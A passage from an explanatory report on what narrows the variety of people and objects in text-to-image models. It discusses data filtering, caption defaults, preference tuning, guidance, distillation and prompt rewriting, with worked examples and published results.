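These studies are weak evidence about gender, race or age. Teotia and colleagues removed captions containing words such as "woman" or "child", because how a model should depict people is a separate, normative question. *GRADE* includes some prompts with people, but for "a person" it checks, for example, whether the person is alone. One of its examples does show a difference in ethnicity that object scores might miss. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.22 and its princesses were consistently white, while those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were more varied.

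The Stable Diffusion releases offer a rough test of whether variety in objects and variety in people change together. XL produced less variety in both. In version 3 Medium, the variety of objects fell sharply, while Gupta and Brown's audit found a more even mix of men and women within occupations than in XL. That improvement may not be real, because their classifier seems to mistake fewer women for men in later releases. If it is real, variety in people and objects can move in opposite directions.

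The variety of people a generator depicts might not change in step with the variety of objects. Google and OpenAI have both published gender results for their generators, and a company that tracks the share of female doctors in its images can correct that share without changing the variety of bottle shapes. A fall in object variety is therefore a reason to test a release on people, but it can't replace that test.

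### How filters remove some people more than others

Before training, developers filter out some of the pictures they collected. This changes the mix of people whenever the filter removes a larger fraction of one group than of another. The clearest account is OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. OpenAI built classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and set them to catch nearly all of these, even if they also removed many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset.

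OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the first tended to produce more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filtering classifiers may also have been biased.

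Captions gave a rough measure of the shift. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words were equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined mentions to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94), or 47.8%. That change is small compared with the near-disappearance of female CEOs. The filter may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than others, or the model may have exaggerated the shift. OpenAI gives no counts for the CEO pictures, so the contrast may also be smaller than it seems.

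OpenAI corrected the shift by making some of the remaining pictures count for more. Suppose the data began with 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and filtering left 430 and 470. Multiplying the training loss for each picture of a woman by 470/430, or about 1.09, would restore the balance. OpenAI did this without naming any groups. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

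weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories of pictures that the filter had made less common. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered model. The method undoes only the filter's effect, so a corrected model would still draw more male than female CEOs.

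The two copies of GLIDE differed only in their data, so this is strong evidence that filtering can reduce the share of women. It doesn't explain why DALL·E 2 drew mostly men, because OpenAI reweighted that model's data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* offers a more direct link to a release. It states that less selective filters enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. But looser filters weren't enough to balance the model, since OpenAI later found that 86% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were men.

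Filtering might also explain the narrowing in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers added a filter to remove sexual content from the training data. Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in its pictures than in version 1.4's, while *GRADE* found almost no change in the variety of objects between 1.4 and 2.1. A filter that mainly removed pictures of women would produce that pattern. But the text encoder changed at the same time, and the two studies used different prompts and measures. Retraining the old model on the filtered data would separate the filter's effect from the text encoder's.

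Developers may also select pictures by predicted appeal. Teotia and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained further on aesthetic pictures. OpenAI's experiment doesn't cover this kind of selection, but stricter selection can turn a slight difference in ratings into a substantial difference in who appears. Suppose two groups are equally common, and pictures of one group score higher by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. If 10% of the lower-scoring group's pictures pass a threshold, about 14% of the other group's do, and the mix becomes 58:42. If only 1% of the lower-scoring group's pictures pass, the mix becomes 63:37.

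### What captions leave unstated

Even an unfiltered dataset can teach a model a narrow default, because captions rarely mention what people consider obvious. People tend to call a yellow banana a "banana" and mention the colour only if it is unusual. Pictures captioned just "banana" therefore vary less in colour than pictures of bananas in general.

The same habit could affect how models depict people. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs of doctors show women, and the captions mention gender for half of the women but none of the men. That leaves 20 women and 60 men captioned only as "doctor." A model that learned perfectly from these captions would draw a woman for 25% of "doctor" prompts, although women make up 40% of the doctors in its data.

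Rassin and colleagues tested this explanation on objects, using Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, whose training pictures came from the public LAION collections. For each concept, they found up to 150 LAION captions that did not specify an attribute, and had the models generate 20 pictures per caption. They then compared the attributes in these pictures with those in the captions' original pictures.

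| Model | Entropy of training pictures | Entropy of generated pictures | Mismatch, training captions | Mismatch, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The mismatch is the share of pictures that would have to change category for the two distributions to agree. It was only 10% to 13% with training captions. The models matched the data somewhat less closely with new prompts, where the mismatch rose to 17% or 18%.

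Teotia and colleagues found a similar link in Meta's in-house model, whose training data they could inspect. The variety of its training pictures correlated with the variety of its default output (0.85). In some cases, however, an attribute was more common in the data but the generated pictures were no more varied.

These results are good evidence that a model's defaults mostly come from its data, at least for objects, but they don't explain why later models vary less. The three models in the LAION test were among the most varied in *GRADE*, and they roughly reproduced the variety of their training pictures. If FLUX.1-dev was trained on similar pictures, its overall score of 0.47 would mean that something else had removed variety. If its developers used a narrower selection, the data could be the whole explanation. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what was in the training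 data.

### Tuning a model towards what people like

After the main training, developers can tune a generator to make pictures that people prefer. They usually start with a reward model, a network that learns from human choices to predict how much people will like a picture. The generator then produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely.

A common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Let q(x) be the original probability of picture x, p(x) its probability after tuning, and r(x) its reward. Training then tries to maximise

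Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one picture to another can't improve the total, so r(x) − β log[p(x) / q(x)] must be the same for every picture. Rearranging gives

p(x) = q(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / constant,

and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(reward/β).

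Suppose a generator draws two kinds of face equally often, and one has a reward 0.2 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, the higher-reward kind becomes exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as common as the other. The mix goes from 50:50 to 88:12, and entropy falls from 1 to 0.53. The mix would be 62:38 with β at 0.4 and 98:2 with β at 0.05.

The result also depends on the starting mix. If the favoured face had made up only 30% of the pictures, tuning with β at 0.1 would raise its share to 76%. Preference tuning can reverse a default as well as strengthen it. For example, if raters liked pictures of young women best, tuning could increase the share of women in a mostly male default while making the people shown younger overall.

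Without the penalty, nothing stops the favoured face from taking over. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe this case with the equation

change in a kind's share = share × (its average reward − the overall average).

In the example, the ratio between the two kinds of face then grows as exp(0.2 × training time). It reaches 88:12 at time 10 and keeps growing until only one kind is left. Stopping early therefore limits the loss of diversity, much as a penalty does.

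The usual training method can also magnify small differences in reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the pictures score 0.80 and half score 0.82, the higher-scoring half gets a value of +1 and the rest get −1. The values would be the same if the scores were 0.60 and 1.00. A very slight preference for one kind of face can therefore affect training as much as a strong one.

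### Measured losses of variety

The best test on faces is in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025). They tuned FLUX.1-dev with two existing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, for 300 steps each. They generated portraits from 800 prompts that named an age, an ethnicity, a gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows, and used a face-recognition network to measure the average similarity between the faces. The last column gives the results of a test of whether the pictures contain what the prompt requested.

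| Model | Reward | Face similarity | Predicted preference | Prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | Preference | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | Preference | 0.391 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO | Preference and prompt match | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO | Preference and prompt match | 0.276 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

When preference was the only reward, faces generated from prompts describing different people became clearly more alike. More uniform lighting may account for part of the change, since Chen and colleagues also found that brightness, contrast and colour saturation varied less. But in their examples, the faces for different people were nearly identical.

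With a second reward for matching the prompt, the faces were no more alike than before tuning, and predicted preference still rose. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to make people look more alike. The second reward probably helped because these prompts specified who should appear. A picture of a young white man loses reward if the prompt is "an elderly South Asian woman", but not if it is "a doctor". The second reward might therefore do nothing to vary who appears when the prompt doesn't specify it.

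The models with the largest losses also did much worse on the prompt test. A company that checked for this would probably not release them, and new releases usually follow prompts better than earlier ones. These experiments show what happens when tuning goes too far, which may not have happened in any commercial model. The two methods also date from 2025, so they can't have caused the narrowing in Stable Diffusion XL, although simpler forms of preference tuning existed by 2023.

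### Rewarding unusual pictures

*DiverseGRPO* tries to keep variety by changing the reward. For each prompt, software measures how different the generated pictures look from one another and sorts them into clusters. Each picture then gets a bonus of

√(pictures in the group / pictures in its cluster),

multiplied by 0.7 and added to its ordinary reward. In a group of 16 with clusters of 12 and 4, the pictures in the large cluster get a bonus of 0.81 and those in the small one get 1.40.

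The bonus grows as a kind of picture becomes rarer, which helps prevent any one kind from dominating. If the clusters matched the two kinds of face in the earlier example, the bonus would cancel the 0.2 difference in reward at a mix of about 60:40, even with no other penalty.

The method also changes when the generator is penalized for departing from the original. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety, because the picture's overall structure forms then. The usual penalty is weakest during those steps. Their version applies a stronger penalty to the first four steps and none afterwards, so the generator can still improve details.

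In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, *DiverseGRPO* produced pictures that were 14% to 19% more varied than Flow-GRPO's, with slightly higher quality scores. The comparison somewhat favors *DiverseGRPO* because the researchers ran Flow-GRPO without its usual penalty, an older way to protect variety. They left the penalty out because it slows the improvement in quality. Variety still fell during training with *DiverseGRPO*, but more slowly.

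The new method has drawbacks. Software has to compare and cluster every group of pictures during training, and extending the early penalty to more steps takes more computing for limited gains. The bonus also rewards any visible difference. In one example, it preserved a rare side view of an elephant. For "a doctor", it might preserve a new camera angle or a different hospital while the doctor remains a white man. Clustering cropped faces would be closer to the goal, but it would have to work even when a group contains no woman or older person to reward.

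### Linking a cause to a release

*Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), which proposes another way to increase variety, says the causes of limited diversity are still not well understood. It notes that earlier work mostly adjusts how a finished model generates pictures and rarely examines where inside the model the variety is lost.

The most useful evidence about a particular release would come from comparing three versions of the model: one from before the data filter, one from before preference tuning, and the final one. An auditor could run the same underspecified prompts on each and see which step changed the mix of people. Companies rarely publish the earlier versions, so outsiders usually get only the final model, which combines the effects of data, captions, architecture and tuning.

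Preference tuning is the easiest cause for outside researchers to test, because they can tune a public model themselves. Chen and colleagues have done so with FLUX.1-dev, and Liu and colleagues with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Researchers could run "a photo of a doctor" a few hundred times before and after tuning, then label the people in the images by hand. This would show whether a preference reward changes who appears when the prompt doesn't specify.

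## How guidance, faster sampling and rewritten prompts change the range of people

Data filtering and preference tuning affect what a model learns. Developers can also change the range of people it depicts afterwards by making each picture follow the prompt more closely, shortening the denoising process, or having other software rewrite the user's prompt.

### Guidance exaggerates what sets a prompt apart

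Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the usual form of guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, as a way to trade variety for picture quality. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt),

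where *w* is the guidance value. At 1, this is just the ordinary estimate with the prompt. At 3, the program moves three times as far from the estimate without it.

A noise estimate is proportional to the slope of the log-probability of the noisy picture, with the sign reversed. Combining estimates therefore amounts to combining log-probabilities, and in the ideal case the result is

guided probability = p(picture) × [p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)]ʷ / constant.

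Suppose a model draws two kinds of face equally often overall, but 70% and 30% of the time for "doctor". The first kind is then 1.4 times as common as usual, and the second 0.6 times as common. With a guidance scale of 3, their weights become 0.5 × 1.4³ = 1.372 and 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108, so their shares become about 93% and 7%. Within-prompt entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.38.

The effect of guidance depends as much on the model's overall mix of faces as on the mix for the prompt. If the first kind of face made up 70% of all the people the model generates, guidance would leave its share of doctors at 70%. If it made up 80%, guidance of 3 would cut its share of doctors to 44%. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt's pictures from pictures in general, even a trait that only a minority of them have. Guidance can therefore tie gender more closely to occupation while the pooled share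 of women hardly changes.

Real samplers only approximate this formula, because they apply guidance to noisy pictures one step at a time. In a two-dimensional example in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but bunched the samples in the centre of the data. With faces, a similar effect could make people within each group look more typical, as well as making the rarer group rarer.

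Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, measured the downside of guidance by how much a user gains from generating extra pictures. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of satisfying any prompt with each picture, while another always satisfies 60% of prompts and never satisfies the rest. With one picture per prompt, the first model succeeds on 50% of prompts and the second on 60%. With ten pictures per prompt, the first succeeds at least once on 99.9% of prompts, while the second still succeeds on only 60%.

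The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with guidance of 1, 3.5 and 7, making 256 pictures per prompt. Guidance of 7 scored highest when only one picture was drawn. With a few more pictures, 3.5 scored higher than 7, and with more still, so did 1, which means no guidance. But FLUX.1-dev scored highest at 3.5 on the same test regardless of the number of pictures, so moderate guidance doesn't always have this drawback. The scores measure how well pictures match their prompts and provide little direct evidence about the people in them.

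### Stable Diffusion XL has a lower default

Stable Diffusion XL uses weaker guidance by default than earlier versions, at least in Diffusers, Hugging Face's free software library for running these models. This is evidence against stronger guidance as the cause of XL's narrower range. The library's pages *Text-to-image*, *Stable Diffusion XL* and *Stable Diffusion 3* give the defaults below. The last column applies the ideal formula to a prompt with a 55:45 skew when the overall mix is even.

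| Release | Default guidance | A 55:45 mix becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.1 | 7.5 | 82:18 |
| XL | 5.0 | 73:27 |
| 3 Medium | 7.0 | 80:20 |

Wilson and colleagues, using default settings, found that skin tones varied much less in XL. If those were the library's defaults, XL produced less variation even though its guidance was weaker. This is evidence against guidance as the cause, but it isn't decisive because two networks can respond differently to the same guidance value.

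Gupta and Brown ran the models at the same guidance setting, 7.5. XL's default is 5, so their audit may exaggerate the gender skew that XL's users normally see. In their pictures, the average distance from a 50:50 split rose by only one point from version 2.1 to XL, and the extra guidance could account for that. Running XL again with guidance of 5 would test this.

Newer models still use guidance. According to Hugging Face's *Ideogram 4*, the model's default settings hold guidance at 7.0 for most of the 48 steps and lower it to 3.0 for the last three. This late drop probably adds little variety, since the overall structure of a picture forms early.

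### Finishing a picture in four steps

Distillation trains a "student" model to do in a few steps what its "teacher" does in dozens. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium normally runs its network 56 times per picture, because each of 28 steps needs one estimate with the prompt and one without. A distilled version can do it in four runs. The student can also learn the teacher's guidance, so it no longer needs the estimate without the prompt. SDXL Turbo, for example, runs in one to four steps with guidance switched off, according to Hugging Face.

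One common method, distribution matching, trains the student to minimise

penalty = Σ student's share × log(student's share / teacher's share),

added up over kinds of picture. Suppose the teacher draws one kind of face 90% of the time and another 10%. A student that draws only the first kind gets a penalty of log(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11, even though it has lost the second kind completely. A student that often draws things the teacher almost never draws gets a much larger penalty. Perfect training would still reproduce the teacher's mix, because only an exact match brings the penalty to zero. Imperfect training tends to drop the rarer kinds.

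Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured the loss of diversity with ten pictures for each of 100 prompts. The average distance between the pictures' embeddings was 20% lower in the four-step distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in the original (0.214 against 0.269), and 17% lower for version 3.5 Medium (0.236 against 0.283).

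When the researchers used the teacher for the first step and the student for the other three, the score recovered to 0.312, above the teacher's own. This fits an observation in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) that distilled models determine a picture's structure almost entirely in one step, while ordinary models take about 30% of their steps to do so.

Tang and colleagues then trained a small correction that operates only in the first step. It raised the students' diversity scores by 37% and 39%, and that of a distilled FLUX.1-dev by 48%. The two Stable Diffusion students ended up more varied than their teachers, but their scores for predicted preference fell by up to 2.8%.

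Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four tests of prompt matching. Every student did better than its teacher with one picture per prompt, but in 16 of the 20 comparisons the teacher overtook the student within 256 pictures. The four exceptions all came from one student, LCM-SDXL, which is trained to follow the teacher's path from noise to picture rather than to match the overall distribution.

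The five pairs differ in many ways, so the researchers also distilled FLUX.1-dev themselves with three methods, using the same data and the same four-step design. A path-following method kept the variety of pictures nearly constant during training. Distribution matching reduced it sharply, even with guidance of 1. The third method, which trains the student against a network that detects generated images, produced pictures that were much less varied than the teacher's throughout training. This is good evidence that the training method affects variety, and that a fast model can still produce varied pictures.

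The loss can be large. For three prompts that both models always satisfied, pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as those from its Turbo version. Anyone auditing "Stable Diffusion 3.5" would need to state which of the two they ran.

There is less evidence about which people appear less often. Tang and colleagues show 25 portraits from one prompt for a smiling woman with long dark hair, but the prompt fixes her gender and much of her appearance. *FAIntbench* ranked XL as less biased than its faster variants, as expected if distillation narrowed the mix of people. Labelling the people in images from a teacher model and its distilled student would test this directly.

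### Restoring variety without retraining

The most direct of several ways to make a trained model's pictures more varied is to adjust the starting noise. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) generate four pictures from four grids of noise and measure how similar they are. They then work backwards through the generator to find small changes to the noise that would make the pictures less similar, and repeat the process. A second score penalizes changes that spoil the pictures.

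On SDXL Turbo, this raised the Vendi Score from 2.0 to 4.0, the maximum for four pictures, and predicted preference rose slightly. On the distilled model FLUX.1 schnell, the Vendi Score rose from 2.0 to 2.8 and predicted preference fell from 0.304 to 0.293. The perfect score on SDXL Turbo is weaker evidence than it appears because the software was optimising a closely related measure. A separate measure of visual difference still rose substantially, from 0.26 to 0.46.

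The optimisation takes extra computing time because each round generates the pictures again and works back through the network. A faster variant skips the optimisation and starts from noise with stronger large-scale patterns. It raised the separate measure from 0.26 to 0.30 on SDXL Turbo and from 0.31 to 0.36 on FLUX.1 schnell.

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the network's internal representations of the pictures, using a method called feature self-guidance. The method generates several pictures together, compares their representations and pushes them apart during roughly the first fifth of the process. It then passes them through the same layer again to bring them back towards something the model can turn into a plausible picture. A setting controls the balance between variety and closeness to the prompt. The method adds little time because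 it needs no outside model to judge the pictures. But it only works on pictures made together, so a user who asks for one doctor today and another tomorrow would not benefit.

*Breaking the Lock-in* found that the average of the internal representation across the whole picture becomes nearly the same for every seed early in generation, which fixes the layout. Its method, representation modulation, works on single pictures and multiplies this average by a number between 0.2 and 0.5 during the first 15% to 20% of the process. The table compares this method with lowering guidance to 2, using Vendi Scores for ten pictures per prompt, with object names as prompts.

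| Model | Unchanged | Guidance of 2 | Representation modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| SANA 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

For Stable Diffusion 3.5, lowering guidance provided about half of the gain. Either change made the pictures somewhat less realistic. The share that fell close to real photographs dropped from 86% to 81% in both cases. Lower guidance is therefore a serious competitor, and anyone can try it by changing one number. (It isn't reliable on every measure. With photo captions as prompts, the Vendi Score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 2.29 to 1.83 at the lower setting, though recall improved.)

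The main tests of these three methods used object prompts or general photo captions and scored whole pictures. Some of the examples are portraits, but the scores don't measure whether gender, race or age became more varied. The methods are promising for making pictures more varied, but their effect on who appears in them will remain untested until someone labels the people in pictures made with and without each method.

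### A second model writes the prompt

In many products, a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) gives the example of "generate a banana", which DALL·E 3 turned into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. The extra detail usually improves the picture, but it also specifies things the user left open.

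When a rewritten prompt describes people, the added details can include race. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which DALL·E 3 expanded "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Because the revised prompt specified each person's race or ethnicity, the image model's default for families hardly mattered.

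Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect how it is rewritten. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a group of rich people" in the spring of 2024, it added the word "diverse" to the prompt, and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompts didn't specify ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed someone who looked young, white and male.

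Such triggers could explain part of the disagreement between studies of DALL·E 3, and researchers who saved the rewritten prompts could check.

### WORLDVIEW: what the rewriting adds about a country

Urman and colleagues built a test called WORLDVIEW to separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of the image model. It has 280 English prompts that describe everyday situations without a location, such as "a living room". Each also has 31 versions that name a place and are written in a local language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers ran them on DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts.

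Their first score measures how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the versions with and without a location. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next. Finland, with Finnish prompts, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. The researchers conclude that the systems treat the US as closest to the default.

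Language may explain some of that. The prompts with no location were in English, as were the American and British ones, while the Finnish ones were translated. The test includes India in both English and Hindi, so comparing them would show how much language contributes.

The second score measures flattening, here the use of a small stock of words for a whole country. Its first part, prevalence, is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to that place. The second, spread, is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Then

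flattening score = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

Swiss and Finnish prompts scored highest. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for Swiss and Nordic places were distinctive, but the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. Prompt rewriters added snow and pine trees to Finnish scenes about politics and advertising, and Alps and chalets to Swiss ones. For Egypt they added pyramids and the sphinx, and for Mexico, sombreros and mariachi bands.

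The exact ranking is less reliable than these examples. It uses a simple average, which doesn't penalise places that score high on one part and low on the other, although the paper gives that as the reason for using it. A place with 20% prevalence and 90% spread scores 0.55, ahead of one with 45% prevalence and 60% spread, at 0.525. A geometric mean, which does penalise imbalance, gives 0.42 and 0.52 and reverses the order. Switzerland's place near the top may depend on the choice of average, but the finding that rewriters put the Alps into unrelated requests doesn't.

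Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changes the pictures by giving both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two open models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all other settings the same. Another model described each picture, and the researchers calculated the flattening score from the descriptions. The test used English prompts about the US, the UK, Australia and India.

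The average score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2-dev. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

Since only the prompt changed, this is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the difference. The experiment covered few places, although a smaller test on Switzerland also found an effect beyond that of language. It also used only one rewriter, a small language model the researchers selected, so ChatGPT users may get different rewrites. Rewriting isn't the only source of stereotypes. Across the three commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive in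 its rewritten prompts.

WORLDVIEW mostly concerns clothes, objects and settings. The main analysis uses one picture per prompt and doesn't count genders, races or ages, so it can't show whether the people depicted vary when a user repeats a request. The same design would work for that question if it used several pictures per prompt and labeled the people in them.

### When added diversity ignores the context

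Rewriters can also add variety where it doesn't belong. This may be why Gemini depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as racially diverse. Google paused Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people three weeks after launching it in early 2024. According to Baum and Villasenor, Google acknowledged that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Critics faulted Meta's image generator for a similar mistake with the American founding fathers.

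Baum and Villasenor present these cases as attempts to increase diversity that backfired. They don't establish which part of Gemini was responsible, but a rule that added "diverse" to every request for a group would have this effect. It would improve images of "a group of doctors" but make images of "German soldiers in 1943" historically inaccurate. A score that only measured variety would rise in both cases, so OpenAI's separate test with historical prompts is useful.

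Dropping the rule altogether would leave the image model's own default, which may be very narrow. Instead, the rewriter has to detect when the request, or the history behind it, already determines who should appear.

### The same model in a different product

A product's output can change while its image model stays the same, with or without a new release. Suppose a prompt rewriter turns 40% of requests for "a doctor" into requests for a woman and 30% into requests for a man, and leaves gender unspecified in the rest. If the image model draws women for 10% of the unspecified requests, users see 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 43% women. A new image model that drew women twice as often by default would raise this only to 46%. Removing the rewriter while keeping the original model would cut it to 10%.

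GPT-Image lets developers choose the rewriting model separately from the image model, so two applications built on the same image model can depict different people. Changing DALL·E 3's filter would also alter who appears in political pictures, even if the generator stayed the same. The system refused 72% of Urman and colleagues' political prompts about mainland China, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

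An auditor could find the source of a change between two releases by saving the rewritten prompts from both and running each set through both image models with rewriting switched off. The results would show whether the people depicted change with the prompts, which would make the rewriter responsible, or with the image model. This test requires companies to reveal the rewritten prompts and let users turn rewriting off. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system in their audit, but around March 2026 xAI's interface began returning an empty field where the rewritten prompt used to be.
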